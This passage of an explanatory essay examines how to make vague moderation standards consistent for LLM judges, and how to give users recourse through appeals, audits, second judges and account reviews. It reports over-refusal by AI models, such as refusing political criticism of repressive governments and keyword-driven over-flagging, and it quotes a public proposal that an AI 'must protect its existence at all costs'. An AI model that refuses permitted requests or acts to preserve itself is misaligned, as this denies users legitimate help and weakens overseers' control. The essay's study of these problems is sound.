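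It is less obvious why the last two revisions worked, because "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" doesn't look much clearer than "minimize long-term risks". The judges may interpret the new version the same way, but entropy would also be close to zero if nearly every ordinary reply failed it or nearly every reply passed. An author should therefore check how many responses fail the revised standard as well as how often the judges agree.

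The 12 judges were also less varied than a reader might assume. They all used the same underlying model, and in a side test three or four of the instructions accounted for most of the disagreement.

### Telling the judge how to read

Judges can also agree more without any change to the text if they all follow the same method of interpretation. He, Nadeem and colleagues tested this with five freely downloadable models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. Without instructions, at least one of the five models dissented in more than half of the conversations on 20 of the 56 rules.

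The researchers tried each of the 12 reading instructions on the five rules that divided these models most. The best instruction for each rule lowered average entropy by 25% to 33%, for example from 0.81 to 0.55 on a rule about recognising a right to equality. But no instruction was best for every rule. Asking for the designer's purpose cut entropy from 0.59 to 0.40 on a rule against making assumptions about the user, but it didn't help on a rule about preferring human control (0.66 with the instruction, 0.64 without it).

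An operator who leaves out the instruction on interpretation gets the model's default reading, which may change when the operator switches models. All five models tended to read rules broadly by default, some more than others, though the tendency reversed on a few rules. These models are now old and fairly small, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that the best instruction depends on the clause.

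### Long definitions with decided cases

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, describe a method that adds text to a definition instead of refining the existing wording. Their definition of harassment is more than 300 lines long. It counts a conversation as harassment only if there is a real target, hostile personal intent, and targeting behaviour such as threats or sustained abuse.

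Each element has its own inclusions and exclusions. For instance, an insult aimed at a chatbot has no real target. Boundary notes distinguish harassment from related categories such as hate speech, and worked examples show the reasoning step by step. The definition also requires separate labels for what the user was trying to do and for any harmful material that appeared. Someone who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker shows harassing intent even if the chatbot refuses to write it.

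To find gaps in the definition, Berlin and Swanda have models from different companies apply it to the same conversations. When the models disagree, an AI tool traces the dispute to a particular section and drafts a small amendment. A person accepts, edits or rejects the amendment, and the models then run again on the same test set. The team adds a permanent ruling to the definition for every dispute it investigates.

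The researchers tested the result on WildChat. Six models each labelled 1,200 conversations per category, once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the full one. The researchers then weighted the results to match real traffic, where harmful conversations are rare. Disagreement fell in all 30 comparisons. The best result was on harassing intent, where GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 22.9 conversations per 1,000 under the paragraph and 0.4 under the full definition, a 57-fold reduction. The worst was a fall from 2.5 to 1.7, for Gemini 3.1 on hateful content.

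Disagreement may have fallen partly because the models flag less. The full definition tells them to flag harassment only when every element is unambiguously present, and models that flag very little can't disagree often. Kappa would correct for this, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* warns against relying on raw agreement alone in such cases. Berlin and Swanda attribute the fall to the explicit exclusions, which do settle real cases.

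They also gave the full definitions to people. The table shows how often, per 1,000 requests, three judges did not all agree on intent, based on 392 requests from the safety test HarmBench.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The gap is about two requests out of 392 for harassment and about 85 for non-violent crime, but one misunderstanding may explain most of the 85. Roughly 100 of the requests resembled "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?" The definition lists piracy as a crime, yet three of the four annotators didn't flag such requests. Reminding them that piracy counts might have removed much of the models' advantage. Berlin and Swanda argue that people can't hold such a long text in mind while they label. That is plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish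 the limits of memory from a lack of training.

Both authors work at Cisco AI Defense, which sells this kind of screening to businesses, so they have a commercial interest in the method. All three categories also concern harm, whereas people who disagree about taste may understand the definition and still want different things.

Even with the long definitions, the three strongest models disagreed 191 times. Berlin and Swanda read a sample and judged most of the cases ambiguous. In one, a user wanted to build a botnet, a network of remotely controlled computers, on their own machines "for learning" and make it as hard to detect as possible. Opus 4.6 accepted the educational purpose, while the other five models treated the request as help with cybercrime. The definition supports both readings. Berlin and Swanda think judges often disagree in such cases because some are more suspicious than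 others before reading anything, and they haven't yet found wording that fixes this.

### Rewriting "substantive and in good taste"

The example forum's operators could apply both methods to their one sentence. They would start by splitting it into substance and taste, because a comment can have one without the other. Political scientists who measure debate already score reasons and respect separately. Splitting seems to make judges more consistent. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) replaced broad scoring dimensions with a fixed checklist for each question, and the correlation between model judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82. The study left comparison with human experts to future work.

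A first draft might read:

1. Judge each comment together with the post it answers.
2. A comment is empty if it gives no information, experience or reason, neither asks nor answers a question, and makes no point that a reader could restate in a plain sentence.
3. A comment is abusive if it insults, threatens or humiliates a particular person.
4. Length, politeness, spelling and humour count neither for nor against a comment. Criticism of what somebody said or did is not abuse.
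5. The forum removes comments that are empty or abusive, and no others.

The operators would then give this draft and some difficult comments to several models and a few regular members. Suppose comment B, in the refund thread, reads "Their refund desk keeps the same hours as Santa." A reader can restate it as "you will never get a refund", so B makes a point.

Comments A and C would probably split the judges. "Lol no" can be restated as "I disagree", which is a plain sentence. C can be restated as "this is a complicated subject", which is one too. The second clause was supposed to catch both of them, so it needs three rulings:

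- Agreement or disagreement without a reason is not a point, unless it answers a question.
- A statement that would fit equally well under any other post is not a point.
- A point counts even if somebody has made it before.

With these additions, the text decides all three comments.

| Comment | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A, in reply to an opinion | Remove | It disagrees and gives no reason |
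| A, in reply to "Has anybody ever got a refund from this shop?" | Keep | It answers a question |
| B | Keep | It makes a point about the shop |
| C | Remove | It would fit under any post |

The person who posted A no longer has to mention five failed attempts to get a refund, because the thread supplies enough context. Adding one reason would fix comment C.

Under the new text, B stays up because the operators decided that humour is no reason for removal. They overruled the 60% of people who would have called the joke a violation, but that doesn't show those people were wrong.

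Nobody has tested this draft on real comments, and it would certainly fail in some cases. For example, somebody might reply "ah, the Portsmouth method", which regulars recognise as a reference to a famous argument on the forum. Whether "a reader" can restate the point depends on which reader the judge imagines. The operators can specify a regular or a newcomer, but the judge still has to guess what that person knows.

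A standard for taste is even harder to write. A joke about a celebrity who died this morning may make a good point and still strike half the forum as vile. The operators could ban such jokes for 30 days after a death, and every judge would apply that rule the same way. But the rule would remove a kind joke on day 29 and allow a cruel one on day 31, so it wouldn't match what people mean by good taste.

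Some disagreement also remained in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), where researchers used about 50 pilot examples to fix their guidelines before five annotators labelled each item. The remaining disagreements were concentrated in particular boundary cases that had no single clear answer.

### What to do with the part that stays vague

The forum should keep "good taste" as advice to authors or as one factor in ranking comments, but it shouldn't remove comments for lacking it. A classifier's judgments of taste may be very consistent and still differ from the members' judgments.

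*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. On two criteria that the researchers class as subjective, the models agreed with one another about as much as the people did. But the models' agreement with people was only 58% and 66% as high as people's agreement with one another. On a criterion with checkable requirements, it was 88% as high. These results are only rough evidence about taste, because one of the subjective criteria was whether an answer contained invented content, and several of the models are old. They still suggest caution about using a model to enforce taste.

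Ranking suits the rest better. Ranking mistakes do less damage than wrongful removals, and the forum doesn't need a yes or no, so it can take the full range of opinion into account and place a joke that bothers 60% of people somewhat lower than one that bothers 10%. The operators should tell members that they do this.

A forum for bereaved people could reasonably object that one cruel joke does more harm than losing ten comments. The forum may be right to remove jokes for bad taste, but then a person should decide and be willing to explain why. Deleting the words "good taste" would be simpler, and He, Nadeem and colleagues suggest that AI developers could borrow the courts' practice of striking down vague rules. But if the words are kept as advice, newcomers can still learn something from them about what the regulars like.

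### Agreement on the wrong answer

Judges can share a misreading, so revising a standard until they agree may produce one that they consistently apply wrongly. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) provides good evidence for this worry, using almost the same procedure as the rewrite above. An AI editor split scoring rubrics from three datasets into 75 smaller criteria and rewrote the clauses on which five model judges disagreed. Afterwards, the models agreed more with one another, but no more with people than before.

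In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) refined a codebook for diagnosing why pupils get mathematics questions wrong. People were involved throughout, and the team revised the codebook over about ten rounds based on disagreements between models and people. On 100 new cases, three models from different companies still agreed more with one another (kappas of 0.76 to 0.78) than with the final human labels (0.52 to 0.60).

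The human labels were open to dispute, since the two researchers who made them had a kappa of 0.59 before they discussed their differences. But the models all tended to diagnose a gap in the pupil's understanding when the transcript contained too little evidence to say. Cohn and colleagues recommend that automated systems keep the option of remaining uncertain.

Shared faults also mean that a large panel of models is weaker evidence than it looks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. If ρ is that correlation, n judges are worth about

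n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent ones. The dependence was even stronger among the most accurate models, including those from different companies.

Cisco's first definition of harassment shows how a clear definition can be wrong. It excluded political criticism of public figures, and on HarmBench it missed 65% of harassing requests. Of the 26 misses, 17 were requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians. All four human annotators had labeled 23 of the 26 as harassment. Models that followed the definition perfectly would have agreed with one another and let all of those requests through. Later amendments reduced the misses to 48%.

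Operators can therefore find bad wording by looking at where models disagree, but agreement is weak evidence that the wording is good. They need a set of comments that people have already judged, and they have to keep it hidden from any person or model that revises the standard.

### Evasion, notice and authority

A precise text also makes it easier to see how to get around it. This matters less for the forum than it might seem, because anyone who wants to get "lol no" past the new second clause has to add a reason, which is what the forum wanted. But a spammer can have a language model attach a plausible reason to every comment. The operators could remove such filler under the old sentence, and the fifth clause of the draft no longer lets them.

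They could get some of that freedom back with a general clause about comments that meet the wording but defeat its purpose. Comments caught by that clause should be moved down the page or sent to a human for a decision, not removed automatically, and the operators should add each new trick to the decided cases. It is hard to say how much evasion to expect, because both research teams tested their texts on existing requests and conversations, written by people who had never seen the definitions. Berlin and Swanda don't publish theirs, on the grounds that people could misuse the detailed descriptions of harm and the hostile examples. That is a fair reason to withhold a text about crime, but it doesn't apply to a forum's rules about jokes.

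Commenters won't study 300 lines before they post, since even paid annotators ignored the line about piracy. A summary only partly solves this. Models gave substantially different verdicts on harassment and non-violent crime with Berlin and Swanda's paragraph definitions than with the full text, even though the paragraphs were derived from it. The forum could print its two main clauses above the comment box, publish everything else, and name the clause and the closest decided case whenever it removes something, so that authors have to read only the part that applies to their comment.

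The last difficulty is choosing who decides. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a codebook with 30 labels for what tutors do in mathematics lessons. Six models applied an early version to new transcripts, and the researchers used the models' disagreements to revise it in several ways. They then measured how often the models' combined labels matched those of two education experts.

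| How the codebook changed | Match with experts |
|---|---|
| No change | 53.4% |
| AI revised it alone | 53.1% |
| Experts edited some of the AI's revisions | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Experts answered the AI's questions about disputed boundaries | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts decided 120 disputed cases and gave reasons, and AI turned these into rules | 64.9% |
| Experts revised it themselves over six months | 57.8% |

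The AI could find a disputed boundary but couldn't determine which side of it the experts wanted. Editing the AI's drafts helped little. The most helpful step was having the experts decide real cases and explain their decisions, which took each of them about three hours. The comparison somewhat overstates how well this quick method works, because the same two experts had already spent six months with the material and had also set the correct answers. The results also come from a single project.

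Experts in a research project have clear authority over their own labels, but a forum's ruling about jokes binds everybody, so an engineer editing the prompt shouldn't be the one to make it. Opening the decision to everyone also has problems. When Anthropic and a partner organisation invited about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an AI, one proposal was that it "must protect its existence at all costs". A small group of named moderators who publish their rulings and can reverse them would probably be enough for most forums.

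### A checklist for AI behaviour specifications

The same tests apply to a document that governs an AI model, whose authors can run them before training begins.

1. Look first at conditions, unclear scope and broad concepts without guidance. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026), these features marked the questions on which people and models disagreed most.
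2. Use something countable where a count captures the aim. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) had two models grade 26 answers. They agreed best on whether an answer combined at least two papers and worst on the most general criterion, though the sample was small.
3. Say whether a clause requires something or only forbids its opposite. Much of the improvement in the rule about torture probably came from settling that.
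4. Tell the evaluator how to read the clause, and test the instruction on that clause. An instruction that helped with one of the rules in the study by He, Nadeem and colleagues did nothing for another.
5. Test the text on the model that will enforce it. When the small GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Opus 4.6 in Berlin and Swanda's tests, it had flagged too much in 93% of cases, often because it matched a harmful keyword and ignored the exclusions that followed.
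6. Have accountable people decide the disputed cases and write down their reasons before an AI redrafts anything. In the tutoring study, AI revision without such rulings achieved nothing.
7. Ask people who didn't write the revision whether it still means the same thing. Without that check, a safety rule can become a request for a song.
8. Reserve refusals, blocks and bans for clauses on which evaluators agree with people nearly as well as people agree with one another. The models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested came close to that on the checkable criterion but not on the subjective ones.

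## Giving users recourse when individual appeals are absent or too many

Better wording reduces wrong removals, but some people will still lose comments they should have kept. The example forum has no moderators, and its operators might say they are too busy to hear appeals. If users appeal 5% of its 68,000 daily removals and each appeal takes three minutes to review, the forum needs 170 hours of review a day, or about 28 reviewers working six hours each. That is close to the earlier estimate of 25, which assumed fewer but longer appeals.

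### When appeals do not scale

On these assumptions, appeals take nine seconds of a reviewer's time per removal, or about 0.6 seconds per comment posted. A forum that gets a million comments a day might earn enough from advertising to pay the 28 reviewers it would need, but a hobbyist could not pay them.

The operators also control part of the workload through the removal threshold. An operator with too many appeals to hear may be removing too many comments. If the forum's operators raised the threshold so that it removed 18,900 comments a day, as in the earlier example, hearing the appeals would take 47 hours and eight reviewers by the same calculation.

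Large companies get far more appeals but also have far more money to spend on reviewing them. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. At three minutes per appeal, reviewing them would take about 2,000 people, which Meta could presumably afford. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, or about 2,200 a day. Reviewing those would take 18 people at three minutes per appeal, or 92 at 15 minutes.

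The objection is stronger when volunteers do the work. Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) report in *AppealMod* that Reddit's volunteer moderators permanently banned more than 4.9 million users in 2021. If 5% of those users appealed, moderators would receive about 245,000 appeals. Moderators told the researchers that they spent considerable time investigating each appeal, while a banned user could file one with hardly any effort. A faulty software update can also produce a month's worth of appeals in a morning, and no operator keeps enough staff to handle that many at once.

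Even then, the objection may hold for comments but not for bans. If the forum banned 100 users a day and they all appealed, eight or nine reviewers could handle the appeals at half an hour each.

### Asking more of people who appeal

Atreja and colleagues tested a way to reduce moderators' workload in r/pics, a Reddit community with more than 29 million members. Over four months in 2022, they randomly divided 880 banned users who appealed into two groups. Moderators could see the control group's appeals immediately. They could see the other group's appeals only after the users filled in a form about their past behaviour and their understanding of the community's norms, which took a median of just under five minutes.

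Only 131 of the 442 people asked to fill in the form did so, which left moderators with 70% fewer appeals to read. They granted 42 appeals from that group and 48 from the 438 users in the control group. The form seems to have discouraged abusive users in particular. Only 9% of people whose first message was toxic finished it, compared with 33% of the rest.

The similar number of successful appeals is encouraging but not conclusive. With so few successes, the form could have done anything from halving a user's chance of success to raising it by about a fifth. Some people with good cases may have given up, and moderators never read abandoned appeals.

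The form also suits some appeals better than others. Moderators wanted to know whether banned users had reflected on their behaviour, but a user who did nothing wrong has no misconduct to reflect on. An operator could fix that by adding the option "I did not break this rule, because…". But few people would spend five minutes defending a one-line joke, so the example forum should use such a form for bans and find other remedies for comments.

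### Warning people before they post

Users who fix a comment before posting it have nothing to appeal. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) tested a Reddit feature that checks a post while the user is writing it. Moderators set a condition, such as that a title must end in a question mark, and choose whether the software shows a message, blocks the post, or does both.

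The experiment randomly gave the feature to some of the 97,616 people who started a post in 33 communities over 63 days. The researchers compared each group's activity over 28 days:

| Outcome | Change with guidance |
|---|---|
| Posts started | −5.7% |
| Posts submitted | −13% |
| Posts still up after 72 hours | +5.8% |
| Posts that users reported | −9.4% |
| Posts that AutoModerator removed | −34.9% |
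| Posts that human moderators removed | no significant change |

People submitted 13% fewer posts, but the number that stayed up rose by 5.8%, so the share of submitted posts that stayed up rose by about a fifth (1.058 / 0.87 ≈ 1.22). The posts also attracted more comments and upvotes. The feature seems to have improved posts, but users were no more active in the communities afterwards.

These results are good evidence for warnings about rules, but weaker evidence for warnings about standards. The conditions were keywords and text patterns, and most of the fall in removals came from AutoModerator, which also matches keywords and text patterns. Human moderators, who handle more of the cases that need judgement, removed about as many posts as before. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that machine learning could extend the method to norms like "Be kind", but they didn't test that.

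Meta warns users about posts that may violate norms requiring judgement. The Oversight Board reports that more than 100 million items triggered a notice during 12 weeks in 2023, 17 million of them under the policy on bullying and harassment. Authors could delete the item and post an edited version. The Board's figures don't show how many people made useful changes, posted the same words anyway, or gave up.

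If the example forum warned authors before they posted instead of removing their comments, its classifier would still flag 49,000 acceptable comments a day, but dismissing an unnecessary warning takes only a few seconds and is less harmful than losing the comment. The forum would have to let authors post despite the warning, or it would just be removing comments earlier. It would also have to watch for people who drop a good joke because of a warning, since an appeals process can't restore a comment that was never posted.

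### Reasons that people can use

If the forum removes a comment, it can name the clause and quote the passage that broke it. The user can then easily fix a long comment that has one insulting sentence.

Giving users a reason doesn't restore their comments, and a language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its decision. The operators can test for this by deleting the quoted passage and running the classifier again on what remains. If it still finds a violation, the passage was probably not the whole reason. The test doesn't work for comment B, because the passage is the entire comment.

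Giving reasons for decisions also helps the forum if authors can respond in a form that software can sort. At the Oversight Board's suggestion, Meta let people who appealed hate speech removals say what their post was for. In February 2024, eight in ten used the option, and a third of those, nearly two million, chose "it was a joke". The Board doesn't report how many of these appeals succeeded, and some of the claims may be untrue. But a reviewer could start by checking a few hundred at random to see whether the system tends to misjudge jokes.

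### A second judge before the removal

The forum can also have a different model check every removal without waiting for an appeal. It would remove a comment only if both models found a violation, and leave it up if they disagreed.

The benefit depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. If each model has error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong about a comment is

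e² + ρe(1 − e).

The table uses the forum's 5% error rate. Its middle row uses a correlation of 0.21, the average that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found among ten model judges.

| Second judge | Acceptable comments removed per day | Violations removed per day | Removals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model and prompt | 49,000 | 19,000 | 28% |
| A model with partly shared errors (0.21) | 12,200 | 18,250 | 60% |
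| A model with independent errors | 2,450 | 18,050 | 88% |

In the middle row, the forum makes 68,000 extra model calls a day, removes almost 37,000 fewer acceptable comments, and leaves up 750 more violations. That is a very good trade-off, though the correlation could be higher for comments than for the tasks in that study, or higher for the highly accurate models that an operator would most want to use.

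An appeal that repeats the first judgment corrects almost nothing. The Oversight Board found that Meta's system had removed a video of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, then rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score, without human review. Two different models can fail in much the same way if neither has the surrounding thread, so the second review should use some information that the first lacked.

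### Penalties that leave room for repair

A wrong removal does more harm if it counts towards a ban. Under Meta's rules, strikes expire after a year and a first strike usually brings only a warning. The Oversight Board wants more steps between a warning and a permanent ban, such as a period when a user can see the platform but not post. It also wants each user to have a page that lists their violations, current penalties and pending appeals.

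Letting removals expire helps users who are occasionally unlucky, but does little for those the model systematically misreads. In the earlier example, users whose style the model misread had an average of 30 wrong removals a year. Even if the forum forgot every removal after 90 days, they would have about seven on record at any time, well above a limit of three. To help them, the operators would have to correct the misreading.

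Experienced moderators also use penalties to find out how someone will behave next. Heitmayer analysed interviews with 32 Reddit moderators and found that their idea of a good discussion broadly matched that of political theory on civility and giving reasons. It differed on treating participants as equals, because the moderators gave priority to excluding people who acted in bad faith. Heitmayer concludes that the quality of a discussion depends on people keeping its norms and repairing breaches through steps such as warnings and temporary bans.

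The word "repair" comes from the study of conversation, where it describes how people deal with misunderstandings. If someone takes a joke as an insult, they object, the speaker explains, and the conversation continues. *Assessing the quality of online dialogue* (Goddard, 2024), a doctoral thesis that set out the same model, found that moderators were less concerned with a breach than with the intention behind it. They used warnings partly to find out what that intention was.

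A final ban ends this process before the user can apologise, explain or behave better, and the moderators lose their best evidence of whether the person was acting in bad faith. If the example forum banned the author of "lol no" after three removals, it would treat someone who never understood the standard the same as someone who had ignored three warnings.

In the interviews, moderators describe their own work, and they may present themselves as more patient than they are. The interviews also don't show how often a warned user improves. An operator could measure that by comparing what users post before and after a first warning. Some breaches don't deserve a second chance. The Oversight Board supported a permanent ban for the user who put a bullseye over a journalist's face, partly because repeated penalties had not changed his behaviour.

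### Reversing every similar decision

When reviewers find one wrong decision, they can look for others with the same cause. The Oversight Board describes a case in which Meta didn't do this. A Meta reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of prohibited images, and software then removed the cartoon wherever people posted it. Users filed 215 appeals and won 98% of them. Meta restored those posts one by one but left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

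The problem was detectable from the appeals long before the 215th. If each appeal had an independent 30% chance of success, about the average for internal appeals under the EU's Digital Services Act, the chance that the first ten would all succeed was about six in a million. A simple alarm that counted reversals per image would have caught the problem and also helped people who never appealed.

Copies of a cartoon are easy to find, but it is harder to define which comments are similar to comment B. The forum would have to keep each removed comment, its thread, the reason the model gave and the version of the prompt. After an appeal or audit showed that the model had misread jokes, the operators would correct the prompt, test it on comments that people had already judged, and rerun it on old removals. Before restoring all the comments the new prompt would allow, they should read a sample,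 since the correction may have let in abuse. People whose comments are restored should also get back any standing they lost through strikes.

Keeping removed comments reduces privacy, and authors may want them deleted. The forum could delete them after six months, the minimum time the Digital Services Act gives users to complain, and tell authors about this limit.

### Auditing a random sample

Even a forum that hears no appeals can measure its mistakes by having people check a random sample of decisions. Suppose the operators expect an error rate p of about 5% and want an estimate within one percentage point (d = 0.01), with 95% confidence. They need

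n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825 decisions.

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, 95% of which lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. If the operators drew many samples of this size, about 95% of them would give an estimate within one percentage point of the true rate. The size of the forum hardly affects how large the sample needs to be. One person spending three minutes on each item could check the sample in 91 hours, so a monthly audit would take about three hours a day.

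A sample of all decisions would contain only about 124 removals, too few to say much about them, so the operators should sample removals separately. In the example, 72% of removals are wrong, and the operators could estimate that figure to within about two percentage points from a sample of 1,825 removals. Missed violations are harder to measure because only about one kept comment in 930 is a violation. A sample of 1,825 kept comments would probably contain about two. The operators could look for more among comments that readers report, but those comments would not be a random sample.

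Auditors should read each comment in its thread without knowing the model's decision, since people tend to defer to software. Under a standard such as "substantive", two auditors should judge every comment separately and publish how often they disagree. Suppose each finds 91 errors among 1,825 decisions, or 5%, but they agree on only 40 of these. Then both auditors consider 2.2% of the decisions wrong, and at least one considers 7.8% wrong. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.41. Reporting the error rate as "5%, give or take one point" would hide this disagreement. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't make the auditors agree more often.

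An audit finds patterns but rarely helps an individual. The forum removes about two million comments a month, so fewer than one author in a thousand would have their removal checked. The audit helps everyone else only if the operators act on it, for example by raising the threshold or running a corrected prompt on old removals.

### Recommendations from the EFF and the Oversight Board

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, published eight recommendations in July 2026. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, address six of them to companies:

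- Use automation to help human moderators, not replace them.
- Disclose when and how automation affects decisions.
- Regularly audit automated systems for bias, especially in languages with little training data, vulnerable communities and conflict zones.
- Let users appeal and provide context, and have human moderators decide appeals promptly.
- Assess how moderation affects human rights and publish the results.
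- Hold outside suppliers to the same principles and audit them too.

The other two are for governments. The EFF asks them not to pass laws that in effect require automated moderation, and not to dictate platforms' design in order to favour or suppress particular expression.

According to leaked Meta documents that York and McSherry cite to support the call for audits, software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This presumably means 77% of the Arabic posts it deleted, not 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts. An audit that combined all languages could have missed the problem.

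The EFF's recommendation on appeals makes no exception for small decisions, so the example forum would need its 28 reviewers, or close to that. That seems excessive for one-line comments if the forum already warns authors, uses a second judge and audits the results. Requiring appeals is much easier to defend for decisions about accounts. York and McSherry also quote the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards from civil society groups, under which companies should automate removals only with "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy" of the process. The principle sets no threshold, but a system whose removals are wrong 72% of the time surely falls short.

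The Oversight Board may soon offer more specific advice. On 1 October 2026 it announced research into language models in moderation (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026) and asked for public comments on how these models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, which cases they should pass to people, how users should be able to appeal, and how to test and audit the models. Meta has given the Board early, confidential access to its new enforcement system, so the Board may learn things that outside researchers can't, but readers may be unable to check them.

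The Board had apparently published no findings by early December, but at least one response is public. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, agrees that language models could improve explanations and leave people more time for difficult cases. But it warns that users hide hatred behind humour and disclaimers. A second judge that restored any post labelled "it was a joke" would make hatred easier to hide, which is another reason to weigh an author's explanation as evidence rather than exempt the post because of it.

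### Refusals, blocks and suspensions in AI services

People who use AI services face the same problem when the model refuses a request, a separate classifier blocks a response, or the company suspends their account.

Rewording a refused request often works, but it leaves no record that the refusal was wrong, and a single user can't tell whether others get the same treatment. An outside audit can find out by testing many requests. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI on requests to criticise governments. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* reports that the ten models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the government was repressive.

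These comparisons are particularly useful for vague standards because researchers can send the same request about two countries and count the refusals without first agreeing on how much criticism a good answer should contain. If the answers differ, the developer should explain why, though there may be a legitimate reason.

Blocked responses are worse if the user doesn't know about them. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic promised to tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request because of national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Without that notice, somebody who got a poor answer might blame the model, the question or themselves, and not realize that there is a decision to dispute.

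A developer could send blocked requests to a second model along with the user's explanation. It should be careful about letting that model lift the block, because no one can take back instructions for making a pathogen the way a forum can remove a comment it restored by mistake. For the most dangerous subjects, the developer should keep the block, have people review a random sample of blocked requests, and adjust the classifier. This would help future users, but a student who wanted a biology reading list would still not get it that day.

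Companies offer the most recourse for accounts:

- Besides the appeal form and data export for banned users, Anthropic lets members of an organisation on hold request a review, and anyone who disputes a warning can email the company. The help page says replies are slower than normal.
- OpenAI includes a link for appeals in the email that notifies a user of a warning. For certain violations, it warns users and gives them time to change before it deactivates the account.
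- Google offers an appeal form for suspended accounts on Antigravity, its coding tool. The writer of *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026) expected the account back within 24 to 72 hours but was still waiting after 90. That is one user's experience, so it doesn't show how long appeals usually take.

Users in the EU can't assume that the Digital Services Act's right to complain covers every refusal or suspension. Anthropic publishes reports on complaint handling under the Act, but only for certain features of Claude.ai that fall within its scope.

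AI companies can also reverse mistakes in bulk. On 5 June 2026 OpenAI restored users it had wrongly suspended and emailed them about their accounts, according to a copy of its notice in Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026). By that record, the incident lasted under three hours. On OpenAI's community forum, however, rvarella complained in *Account Deactivated* that the company was rejecting appeals without explanation even though a bug had deactivated accounts. A reply, apparently from OpenAI's support staff, confirmed the fault and asked anyone still locked out to open a support ticket. A company that knows when a fault occurred should search for the affected accounts itself and tell its reviewers about the fault before they reject more appeals.

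### Matching recourse to the stakes

Operators should devote more resources to recourse when the person stands to lose more. The table lists a reasonable minimum for each kind of decision, on top of regular audits for all of them.

| Decision | What the person may lose | Minimum recourse |
|---|---|---|
| A forum hides a comment or moves it down | Some readers | A label the author can see, and a button to dispute it |
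| A forum removes a comment | One contribution | A warning before posting, a specific reason, and a second judge that sees the thread |
| An AI model refuses a request | An answer, often only briefly | A reason, a chance to add context, and a way to report the refusal |
| A classifier blocks an AI response | An answer, with no chance to explain first | Notice of the block, and human review of a sample; a second judge where a wrong release would do little harm |
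| A service suspends an account for a fixed time | Conversations, and perhaps income | Automatic expiry, a written appeal, and a person's decision well before the suspension ends |
| A service closes an account permanently | Contacts, data, work or reputation | Prior warnings unless there is serious danger, detailed reasons, data export, and a written appeal to a person who can restore the account |

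Someone who opened an account yesterday loses little if it closes, while a family business may lose most of its customers. Reviewers should take urgent cases first, but they shouldn't rely only on users' claims of urgency, since everybody has a reason to make them. The age of the account and whether the user pays for it are easier to check.

An accusation can also matter more than the penalty. A week's suspension for "low-effort comments" is a nuisance, but the same suspension for child abuse material could ruin someone's reputation if others found out. A human reviewer should check that kind of accusation before the service makes it, even if the suspension would expire automatically.
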